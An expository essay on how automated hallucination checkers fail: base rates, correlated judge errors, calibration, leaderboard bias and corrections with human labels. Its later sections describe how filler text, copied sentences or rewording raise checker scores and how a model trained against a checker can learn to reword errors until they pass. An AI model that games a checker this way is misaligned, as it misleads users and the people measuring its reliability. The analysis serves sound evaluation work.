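The first factor depends on the system that writes the claims and the second on the checker. Here the second is 0.30/0.85, or about 0.35, so a pass cuts the odds that a claim is unsupported to roughly a third of what they were. Those odds can still be high if the base rate of unsupported claims is high, and base rates vary a lot. In *HalluScan*, the share of hallucinated answers differed 37-fold between subject areas, although the models that wrote the answers were very small.

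### Why balanced accuracy can't answer the question

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate. It equals $1 - (m+f)/2$, so two checkers get the same score whenever their miss and false alarm rates have the same sum. The checker above scores 77.5%. At a base rate of 10%, other checkers with that score could have a false omission rate anywhere from 0% (no misses, and false alarms on 45% of supported claims) to 4.8% (misses on 45% of unsupported claims, and no false alarms).

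Real checkers do differ this much. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested Jev and four other "decision models" of the same kind and compared them with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. One test used 2,675 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained something that the source didn't support. Three of the models had practically the same balanced accuracy. The last column follows from their error rates:

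| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Passed answers with an unsupported part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 4.3% |

An answer passed by Perplexity's model is more than three times as likely to contain an error as one passed by GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol raised about 500 false alarms, compared with 55 for Perplexity's model. These figures are for whole answers, over a third of which contained an error. The figures in the last column would be lower for single sentences from a careful system, which are less often wrong.

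### Published rates for a small checker

Godbole and Jia measured miss rates averaging 30.6% and false alarm rates averaging 16.0% for MiniCheck-7B on LLM-AggreFact's validation set, nearly the same as in the invented example. At these averages, the false omission rate is 3.9% if the base rate is 10%, and 13.5% if it is 30%.

Averages over such different datasets can mislead, though, so here is the same calculation for six of them, each with its own base rate:

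| Dataset | Unsupported before checking | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Unsupported among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13% | 69.5% | 6.0% | 10% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 18% | 36.3% | 9.4% | 8% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 20% | 47.5% | 8.4% | 11% |
| WiCE | 67% | 13.7% | 15.7% | 25% |
| REVEAL | 77% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 35% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 83% | 9.3% | 35.3% | 41% |

MiniCheck-7B has its lowest miss rate on FactCheck-GPT, but a pass is least reliable there because so few of the claims were supported. On AggreFact-CNN, only 13% of claims are unsupported before checking, but the checker misses most of them, so about 10% of those that pass are still unsupported. Wrong labels probably inflate that miss rate, as the earlier estimates for this dataset suggest. Checking roughly halves the share of unsupported sentences on the two TofuEval datasets, which are perhaps the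 closest to an ordinary summarising product.

### From one claim to a whole answer

People usually read answers, not single claims. If 20 claims have all passed and each has an independent 3.8% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one of them is unsupported is

$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{20} \approx 54\%.$$

If 10% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an unchecked answer with 20 claims has an 88% chance of containing at least one error. After checking, the chance is about 18% for a five-claim answer. It would be between 63% and 80% for the short biographies that *MiniCheck* uses as an example, which contain 26 to 41 facts.

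The same thing happens with human labels. In TofuEval-MediaSum, annotators marked 19% to 20% of the sentences from each of six summarisers as unsupported, but 38% to 49% of the summaries contained at least one such sentence.

Independence is a strong assumption, and errors within an answer probably cluster. If a model confuses the library's donor with the city, every sentence that relies on the confusion will be wrong. Those sentences may also overlap with the source in the same misleading way, so the checker may pass several of them. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer answers. Suppose 15% of the passed claims are unsupported in a fifth of answers, and only 1% in the rest. The average is still 3.8%, but the share of 20-claim answers with at least one unsupported claim falls from 54% to 34%. The answers in the worse fifth contain three unsupported claims each on average.

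The share of claims that are unsupported doesn't determine the share of answers that contain an error. Two of the six summarisers had almost the same share of unsupported sentences (19.2% and 20.0%), but 49% of the first one's summaries contained an error, compared with 39% of the second one's. The gap could be explained by the first summariser writing longer summaries or by its errors being less clustered in the same summaries.

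In an extreme case described in *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), a filter that worked claim by claim kept 81% to 98% of the supported claims, but almost no answer had all its remaining claims supported. This isn't surprising, since only about 45% of the claims left by a similar filter were supported. The filter's settings controlled how many claims survived, but didn't directly control whether an answer still contained a wrong one.

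### Why a second checker adds less than it seems to

One remedy is to run two checkers and show only the claims that both pass. If the second also has a 30% miss rate and a 15% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, only 9% of unsupported claims pass both. The false omission rate in the first example drops from 3.8% to 1.4%, but the combined false alarm rate rises to 28%. If the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, adding it has no effect.

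There is good evidence that language models make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine large models from seven developers label 1,000 entailment pairs, each with labels from 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, while the number expected from independent errors was less than one. When all nine agreed on a label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

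Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that equivalent number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

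Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels. However, human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs by difficulty.

If the two checkers' misses in the example have correlation $\phi$, the share of unsupported claims that both miss is $m^2 + \phi\, m(1-m)$. With $\phi = 0.39$, this is 17% instead of 9%. If false alarms have the same correlation, the false omission rate is 2.4%, so adding the second checker gives slightly more than half the improvement expected without correlation.

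Choosing a checker from another developer makes shared errors somewhat less likely. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to assess product labels for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Even so, its ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

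Combining models has mostly not helped with hallucination detection either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined models from different families in three ways, and none of the combinations beat the best single model. On the RAGTruth answers, Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of three decision models did worse than the best one alone. They did gain about 2 points of balanced accuracy by sending Jev the fifth of answers on which Perplexity's model was least confident.

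Their results also show that Perplexity's model missed most of the hallucinations that GPT-6 Sol missed, even though both models were wrong on only 13% of the answers that at least one of them misjudged. That overlap is low almost entirely because GPT-6 Sol flags far more answers. It made 56 misses and 499 false alarms, while Perplexity's model made about 297 misses and 55 false alarms. Given those totals, an overlap of 13% means that both misjudged the same 100 or so answers. At most 55 of these can be shared false alarms, so at least 45 of GPT-6 Sol's 56 misses were shared. Adding Perplexity's model to GPT-6 Sol would therefore reduce the share of bad answers among those passed from 4.3% to 3.5% at best.

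### Better writers may make harder errors

When the model that writes the claims improves, the base rate falls and a pass becomes safer, provided that the miss rate stays the same. In the first example, halving the base rate to 5% halves the false omission rate to 1.8%. But a better model may mainly stop making the errors that checkers catch easily. If the miss rate doubles to 60% as the base rate halves, the false omission rate is 3.6%, and nearly all of the gain for readers of passed claims is gone. (They would still see fewer unsupported claims than without a checker.)

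The clearest evidence for such a rise comes from a different task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 missed 32% of the wrong solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so easier problems can't explain the difference.

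Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to differences in the errors that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, whereas a strong model tends to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. It's unclear how far this applies to checking against a document, because the judges in this study had no source to consult and often worked out their own answer for comparison.

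There is some evidence from grounded answers too. Liu and colleagues split the RAGTruth results by the model that wrote the answer, with these balanced accuracies:

| Answers written by | Perplexity's decision model | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 models | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 54% | 66% | 80% |

On answers from the stronger writers, Perplexity's model is close to chance. If its false alarm rate there is near its overall 3.2%, it misses almost 90% of the answers that contain an error. A pass then barely changes the odds. (In general a pass is evidence of support only if $m$ is smaller than $1-f$, since otherwise unsupported claims pass at least as often as supported ones.)

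Part of this drop comes from the number of errors per answer. Perplexity's model caught 57% of the answers with one unsupported passage and 96% of those with three or more, because several errors give a checker several chances to catch one. If stronger writers make fewer errors per answer, the miss rate per answer rises even if each error is as easy to catch as before. The subtlety of the errors also seems to matter, since the model caught 71% of answers with an obvious error but only 42% of those whose errors were all subtle.

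GPT-6 Sol's accuracy held up on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both are far weaker models than it is. The test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol would do as well on answers from a model of its own generation, which is now the more relevant question. It seems safer to assume that a small checker's miss rate on a current model's output is above the benchmark average.

### Does a score of 0.95 mean 95%?

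Most checkers produce a score as well as a pass or fail verdict. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the claim is supported only if the checker is *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the claims it scores near 0.95 really are supported. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, where zero is perfect. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

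*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) reports a good result for AlignScore, with an error of 0.05 on claims from long answers. Over 40% of the claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so the scores weren't all close to a plain yes or no. In one example, the source text put the ripening of most chestnuts within a period of 10 to 30 days, and a model wrote that this period is the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gave the claim 0.61, which seems about right for a claim the source only half supports.

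However, the test was unusual because the models were prompted to take half of their claims from the retrieved text and half from their own knowledge. As a result, about 62% of the claims were unsupported. GPT-4o with web search assigned most of the support labels, so the result partly measures AlignScore's agreement with GPT-4o.

The checkers in the study by Liu and colleagues were overconfident. Across five kinds of hallucination, four of the decision models had calibration errors between 0.083 and 0.136, and GPT-6 Sol's was 0.157. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. When the decision models compared an answer with its source, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A checker's confidence therefore helps only a little in deciding which passes to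 doubt.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, so a checker can be well calibrated on a test and badly calibrated in a product. Suppose that on a test where half of the claims are unsupported, a claim scoring 0.95 has a 95% chance of being supported, or odds of 19 to 1. In a product where only 10% of claims are unsupported, the odds of support before checking are nine times higher, so the same score corresponds to a 99.4% chance if the checker otherwise behaves the same way. Where 80% are unsupported, it corresponds to 83%. In *MiniCheck*'s synthetic training data, 42% of the examples from one method and 65% from the other are unsupported. These shares are much higher than in most products, so there is no particular reason to expect MiniCheck's scores to be correct probabilities there.

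A user who sees only "supported" misses the rough information in the score. In the library example, all three sentences got the same mark, although the wrong one had the lowest score. Suppose that 195 of the 795 passed claims in the first example scored below 0.9, and that these included 18 of the 30 unsupported ones. A passed claim scoring below 0.9 would then have a 9% chance of being unsupported, compared with 2% for the other 600. Without the scores, a reader with time to look up only a few claims can't tell which to check first. Showing the score would help less with a checker like GPT-6 Sol, which makes most of its errors at high confidence.

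## Can a measured hallucination rate be trusted?

A published hallucination rate is usually the share of a system's outputs that a checker flags. It includes the checker's false alarms and leaves out the errors it misses, so it equals the true rate only when the two are equal in number.

### How verdicts become a rate

On the HHEM leaderboard, the best-known public example, Vectara calculates each language model's rate as follows:

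1. Give the model more than 7,700 articles, one at a time. Ask for a summary that uses only information in the article and is at most a fifth of its length.
2. Score each summary against its article with HHEM. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Divide the number of flagged summaries by the number of articles that the model summarised.

Refusals don't count towards the rate, so a model could improve its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. The rate is calculated per summary, so a summary with one bad sentence counts the same as one with five.

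In the first results on these articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the checker seems to have stayed the same. The *hallucination-leaderboard* page from the software agency DEV.co lists it as HHEM-2.3, with the last update in May 2026.

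With 7,700 articles, chance alone would rarely move a rate of 13.6% by more than about 0.8 percentage points. But adding articles would not reduce the bias from the checker's own errors, because those push the rate in the same direction every time.

### What misses and false alarms do to the rate

As before, $p$ is the true share of unsupported outputs, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The checker flags the unsupported outputs that it catches and the supported ones that it gets wrong, so the measured rate $a$ is

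$$a = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose 10% of a system's claims are unsupported and the checker misses 30% of them. If its false alarm rate is 2%, the measured rate is 7% + 1.8% = 8.8%, which is close to the true 10%. If its false alarm rate is 15%, the measured rate is 7% + 13.5% = 20.5%. That is about twice the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged claims are false alarms.

Misses and false alarms cancel out when $pm = (1-p)f$, which happens at a true hallucination rate $p$ of $f/(m+f)$. MiniCheck-7B's average miss rate ($m$) on LLM-AggreFact is 30.6% and its average false-alarm rate ($f$) is 16.0%, which puts that point at about 34%. The measured rate is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it. Most current systems are presumably well below 34%, so false alarms affect their measured rates more than misses do, even though misses do more harm to readers.

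Rearranging the formula shows what happens to comparisons:

$$a = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

In the example with more false alarms, the measured rate is 15% plus 0.55 times the true rate. Halving the true rate from 10% to 5% lowers the measured rate only from 20.5% to about 17.8%, and a system that never hallucinates would still have a measured rate of 15%. Ranking systems by measured rate still gives the correct order as long as $m$ and $f$ are the same for every system.

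Solving for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{1-m-f}.$$

With the correct error rates, a 15% false alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, a measured 20.5% becomes 5.5/55, or 10%. Assuming a false alarm rate of 10% instead gives 10.5/60, or 17.5%. The result is this sensitive to the false alarm rate because most of the measured rate consists of false alarms, so a small mistake about them is large compared with what remains after subtracting them. A mistake about the miss rate has less effect here. Assuming 40% instead of 30% gives 12.2%.

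### What Vectara knows about its checker

Correcting a leaderboard's hallucination rates would require HHEM's error rates on the leaderboard's own summaries, but Vectara reports no human check of those summaries. The closest evidence is Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares the commercial HHEM-2.3 with the freely available HHEM-2.1-Open on two human-labeled datasets.

HHEM-2.3 did much better. On news summaries from RAGTruth, it caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated responses at every document length, while the open model never caught more than 37.7%. On summaries of council meetings from TofuEval, the reported scores imply these error rates for HHEM-2.3:

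| Length of the source | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,608 characters | 77.9% | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| Over 4,608 characters | 86.0% | 26.8% | 1.2% |

If these rates also held on the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% would correspond to a true rate of 17% to 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% to a true rate of 1% to 3%. The true gap between the two models would then be larger than the measured gap.

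They may not hold, because the leaderboard includes articles of up to 32,000 tokens, many times longer than 4,608 characters. Both test collections also predate current models, whose errors may be harder to catch. RAGTruth may be an unusually easy test for HHEM as well. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, disclose that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth's training data. Other details of its training are confidential.

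HHEM's false alarm rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries can't exceed that model's measured rate of 3.3% on the leaderboard, as long as HHEM flags unsupported summaries more often than supported ones. But the false alarm rate could be higher for other models. Checkers tend to reject faithful text that rewords its source, so a model that paraphrases freely may get more false alarms than one that copies. If HHEM missed 30% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsupported summaries, that model's measured rate of 13.6% would mean a true rate of 17% with a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 6% with a false alarm rate of 10%. Telling which is closer would require human labels for some of those summaries.

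The same problem affects other patterns in the results. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer and more technical articles, which it expected because such articles are harder to summarise, but they may also be harder to check.

Rates from different versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable either. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1 as its checker. The later version changed the articles, prompt and checker, and its rates are much higher. Vectara attributes the increase to harder articles, but a checker that catches twice as many errors would also raise every model's rate, so part of the increase may come from the new checker.

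### Comparing the leaderboard with human labels

Tamber and colleagues compared the older leaderboard with a human ranking of ten language models. The leaderboard reversed the human order for 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models. A random ranking would reverse about 22, so the leaderboard was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

This probably exaggerates the checker's failings. The human ranking came from FaithBench, a deliberately hard set of summaries, and HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements decided which articles went into it. People found an unwanted hallucination in 396 of its 750 summaries, or 53%. Some models may cope better than others with such difficult articles, so the two rankings could differ even with a perfect checker. The human ranking also changes depending on whether it counts harmless additions and debatable cases.

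Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, in which a large model judges a summary after reading other summaries of the same article with hallucinations already marked by people. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%, compared with 69% for the best method without such examples, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 16 to 6. The accuracy figures exclude summaries with ambiguous labels. FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (19%).

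Three language models from different developers showed little sign of favouring their own summaries when they acted as judges. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself just behind o3-mini.

FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article. That works for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, where each new model's summaries can be compared with summaries that people have already annotated. It doesn't help a company measure a chatbot's error rate on its own customers' questions.

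### Five checkers, five rates

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a checker will overstate or understate a system's error rate. Godbole and Jia demonstrated this on TofuEval-MediaSum, where six summarisers each left 19% to 20% of their sentences unsupported. The table shows how far the measured rates were from the human-labelled ones, in percentage points, as a range across the six summarisers.

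| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Error per claim | Error per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | −12.9 to −6.6 | −29.8 to −12.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | −5.6 to −1.4 | −11.5 to −3.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | −4.8 to −0.7 | −9.6 to −2.9 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | +3.4 to +7.7 | +1.9 to +15.4 |
| MiniCheck from AlignScore | 68.8% | +11.2 to +15.1 | +19.2 to +29.8 |

The largest underestimate and the largest overestimate were for the same summariser. Human annotators found an unsupported sentence in 49.0% of its summaries. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19.2% of the summaries and the MiniCheck version that started from AlignScore flagged 78.8%, although the two checkers have almost identical balanced accuracy. The errors are larger for summaries than for single claims because one flagged sentence makes the whole summary count as hallucinated.

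GPT-4-turbo also ranked this summariser first of the six, whereas the human labels ranked it last. The differences between summarisers in the human labels are small enough to be chance, so it may not be the worst. But the human labels don't support calling it the best, and a developer who relied on GPT-4-turbo would have picked it.

A checker can't be relied on to err in the same direction on every dataset. Godbole and Jia found that most of the checkers understated error rates on some datasets and overstated them on others. On RAGTruth's questions, MiniCheck-7B overstated the error rates of the weaker systems by 15 to 20 points.

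The test of rankings used eight datasets with answers from six or more systems. For every pair of systems, it checked whether the human labels and the checker's verdicts agreed on whether there was a statistically significant difference. MiniCheck-7B disagreed with the human labels on 20% of the pairs on average, and GPT-4-turbo on 26%. In these cases, the checker either missed a significant difference or found one that the human labels didn't show. No checker reversed a significant difference.

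That is reassuring about large gaps between systems. But leaderboards usually show the raw order whether or not the differences are significant, and the checkers got some pairs in that order wrong. MiniCheck-7B reversed 4 of the 15 pairs on two of the datasets.

The formula for the measured rate predicts missed differences between summarisers. On TofuEval-MeetingBank, the best summariser had a true hallucination rate of 11.8% and the worst 22.4%. Given MiniCheck-7B's error rates on that dataset (36.3% misses and 9.4% false alarms), the formula predicts measured rates of 15.8% and 21.6%, close to the actual measured rates of 16.1% and 21.3%. The checker shrank a gap of almost 11 points to about 5, and it detected none of the five significant differences between summarisers.

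The formula works less well when a checker misjudges some systems more than others. On RAGTruth's recent news, GPT-4-turbo, acting as the checker, overstated the error rate of the small open model with the lowest rate by 7.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing a small model with a large one would therefore have been unfair to the small one, and applying the same correction to both would not have fixed this.

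### Correcting a rate with human labels

Godbole and Jia also tested whether a small set of human labels could repair the measured rates. They used MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth, each with answers from six systems. They adjusted the checker using labelled claims from one system, then measured its errors on the other five, repeating this with each system in turn. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points:

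| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold tuned for the right rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction formula made the estimated rates less accurate on three of the four parts. Its estimates were least accurate when the labels came from GPT-3.5, the system with the lowest true error rate. With those labels, the corrected rates on CNN/DM news were off by an average of 65.6 points, which makes them useless.

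A good system produces too few unsupported claims to estimate the checker's miss rate reliably. Suppose a checker misses 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of supported ones, and the labelled sample contains only four unsupported claims. About one time in twelve, the checker will catch at most one of them. If it catches one, the estimated miss rate is 75%, and the correction formula turns a measured hallucination rate of 8.8% into almost 30%, when the true rate is 10%. If it catches none, the formula's denominator is negative and the result is meaningless. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best system to estimate the miss rate.

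Tuning the threshold worked better. The threshold is set so that the number of claims flagged in the labelled sample equals the number that are unsupported. Some flags are still wrong, but there are as many misses as false alarms, so they cancel out in the measured rate. Tuning for balanced accuracy instead made the rates worse on all four parts, probably because when errors are rare, it accepts many false alarms to catch a few more errors.

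This fix also has a limit, since misses and false alarms cancel out only near the true hallucination rate of the system used for tuning. A checker with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 3.3% measures a true rate of 10% correctly, but it measures a true rate of 30% as 23.3%. On RAGTruth, the measured rates were still off by an average of 2 to 6 points, which is accurate enough to separate a poor system from a decent one but not to rank two good ones.

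### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

A more reliable method is to have people label a random sample of the claims being measured. Suppose a checker flags 20.5% of 100,000 claims from one system. People then label 500 of the 100,000 claims, chosen at random, and find that 52 (10.4%) are unsupported, while the checker flagged 103 of the same 500 (20.6%). The checker overstated the rate in the sample by 10.2 percentage points, so the estimate for all 100,000 claims is 20.5% − 10.2%, or 10.3%.

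Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Write $v_i = 1$ if the checker flags claim $i$ and $y_j = 1$ if a person marks claim $j$ as unsupported. With $N$ claims in total and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - v_j).$$

The first term is the measured rate and the second is the average correction. If the sample is random and the labels are right, the estimate is correct on average, however bad the checker is. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the miss rate or the false alarm rate, or dividing by a number that might be close to zero.

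A bad checker does make the estimate noisier. With this simple version, it can even be noisier than ignoring the checker and using the 500 human labels alone. A refinement multiplies every $v$ by a weight between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of an unreliable checker. For a true rate of 10%, a miss rate of 30% and 500 labels, the 95% margins of error are as follows, assuming that the checker has run on so many claims that chance in its own total is negligible:

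| False alarm rate | Human labels alone | With the checker, simple version | With the checker, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.8 points |
| 15% | ±2.6 points | ±3.4 points | ±2.4 points |

If the checker raises few false alarms, using it with 500 labelled claims gives an estimate as precise as about 1,040 labels would give alone, but if it raises many, the equivalent is only about 600. Running the checker on another million claims wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample.

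Every system needs its own human-labeled sample, because a checker's errors may differ from one system to the next. Vectara's older leaderboard covered over 130 models, according to Tamber and colleagues. At 500 labels per model, that would take more than 65,000 human judgments, which helps explain why public leaderboards rely on the checker alone. A company that wants to know the error rate of one product can probably afford a few hundred labels.

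### Scores that rise without better summaries

In the cases so far, the checker only measured what the systems wrote. When developers also use its scores to choose or train systems, they may also select for anything besides factual accuracy that raises those scores.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested how factuality checkers' scores respond to corrections and to harmless rewording. They used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source, and versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in harmless ways, such as by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good checker's score should rise for the corrected version and barely change for the harmless rewrite.

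Only a prompted GPT-4o-mini consistently changed its scores more after a real correction than after a harmless rewrite. The scores of several specialised checkers, including SummaC and AlignScore, sometimes changed more after the harmless rewrite. GPT-4 may have introduced occasional errors while rewriting, but Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

Most of the checkers also scored an inconsistent summary higher when a random sentence from the source was added to the end. This is partly because SummaC and AlignScore average over sentences. In the earlier SummaC example, adding a copied sentence with a score of 1 would raise the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence would still be there.

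More worryingly, Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding a short piece of filler with no factual content to each summary raised the scores of most specialised checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. That is about as much as real corrections raised them, and often more than the difference between summaries by small models and by much larger ones. The filler alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

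A rise in the average score doesn't translate directly into a lower hallucination rate, because a summary's verdict changes only when its score crosses the threshold. Some scores do cross it. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose for its large effect, AlignScore's score for a claim rose from 0.33 to 0.76. In another, MiniCheck's score rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the threshold.

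A developer could benefit from this without trying to cheat, for instance if a chatbot's usual style included stock phrases that raise its scores. Some ways of lowering a rate would work even against a perfect checker. If an answer has 10 claims and 2 are unsupported, adding 10 sentences copied from the source cuts its per-claim rate from 20% to 10%, but the reader still gets both errors. Vectara's limit on summary length and its rule against counting refusals in a model's favour block some of these methods.

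### Training against a checker

The pressure is strongest when the checker's verdict is the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it writes and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Several groups now use this to reduce hallucination. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a factuality-aware version for models that reason at length, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to both short and long answers. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) adds detailed checks against the retrieved documents to training and reports more consistent answers on two financial datasets.

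The effect on the model's writing depends on how the reward counts claims. If the reward is the share of an answer's claims that pass, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the answer. The safest answer is a single obvious statement. Vague wording also helps, since "The renovation cost millions" is harder to get wrong than "The renovation cost £3.1 million". Training on this reward can make a model less informative, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

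Developers can reward detail instead, say with one point for every claim that passes and minus one for every claim that the checker flags. Now the checker's misses matter. If the model thinks a claim has a probability $q$ of being supported, the claim passes with probability

$$q(1-f) + (1-q)m,$$

and adding it pays whenever this is above 50%. With a perfect checker, the model should include claims that are more likely right than wrong. With a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 15%, it should include any claim with $q$ above 36%, so it gains from adding claims that it considers probably wrong. For types of claim where the checker misses more than half of the errors, adding one pays even if the model knows it is unsupported.

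Training can also make the measured rate stop meaning what it did before. Take a model that writes 100 unsupported claims in every 1,000, and a checker that misses 30 of them and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The measured rate is 8.8%. Two very different outcomes of training would then look almost the same:

| After training | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the 70 errors that the checker catches | 3.2% | 1.9% |
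| The model rewords those 70 errors until they pass | 10% | 1.8% |

In both cases the checker now misses every remaining error. Correcting the measured rate with the checker's old error rates gives roughly zero for both models, because the correction still uses the old miss rate of 30%. Real training probably produces a mixture of the two cases, and measuring how much of each requires new human labels.

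The same caution applies to leaderboard positions. AntTech's *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes how a team at Ant Insurance reached first place on the public HHEM leaderboard using reinforcement learning with a reward that combined several measures. If a reward resembles the checker behind a leaderboard, a high position is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be for a model trained without that reward, though the training may well have made the team's model more faithful.

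Using a different checker for the evaluation helps somewhat. For example, the steered summariser from Harary and colleagues beat a larger model according to MiniCheck-7B but not according to GPT-4.1. Since checkers from different developers also miss many of the same errors, a second checker can't fully replace human review. Godbole and Jia recommend that anyone who says one system hallucinates less than another check by hand the verdicts on claims from both.

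## What does a "verified" or "grounded" label actually assure?

A "grounded" or "verified" label on an AI product's answer means only that a checker compared some sentences with a text and the answer passed. The answer can still be wrong in several ways. Many users presumably take the label to mean that the answer is right, and they rarely see a hallucination rate.

### From a pass to a right answer

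Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks a council chatbot on a Tuesday whether the charity can use a meeting room at the Harlow Street library that Saturday. The chatbot finds this page (invented, like the library):

> **Room hire.** Meeting rooms cost £12 an hour, plus a £100 deposit. Bookings need seven days' notice. The rooms are on the first floor. The ground floor has step-free access.
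>
> **Proposals for next year.** Registered charities can use the rooms free of charge.

It answers:

> Saturday should be no problem! The rooms normally cost £12 an hour. Registered charities can use them free of charge. The meeting rooms have step-free access.

The product marks the answer as grounded, but the treasurer can't rely on any of it:

1. The document is out of date. The page is older than the renovation, and a room now costs £15 an hour, so the claim about the price is supported and false. The same thing would happen if the search had found another library's page.
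2. The claim about charities is out of context. The page contains the sentence almost word for word, but under a heading about proposals. A checker that splits the page into chunks may receive the sentence without the heading.
3. The checker skipped a sentence. "Saturday should be no problem!" looks like small talk, so the checker didn't treat it as a factual claim. But it's the answer to the treasurer's question, and it's wrong because Saturday is only four days away.
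4. The answer leaves out the £100 deposit. A checker goes through the sentences in the answer, so a missing fact has no effect on the result.
5. The claim about step-free access is a missed error. Nearly all of its words are on the page, but the page uses them about the ground floor.

Only the last of these is clearly the checker's mistake. Passing the claim about charities is also a missed error if the checker received the whole page, but if it received the sentence without the heading, its verdict was correct for the text it had.

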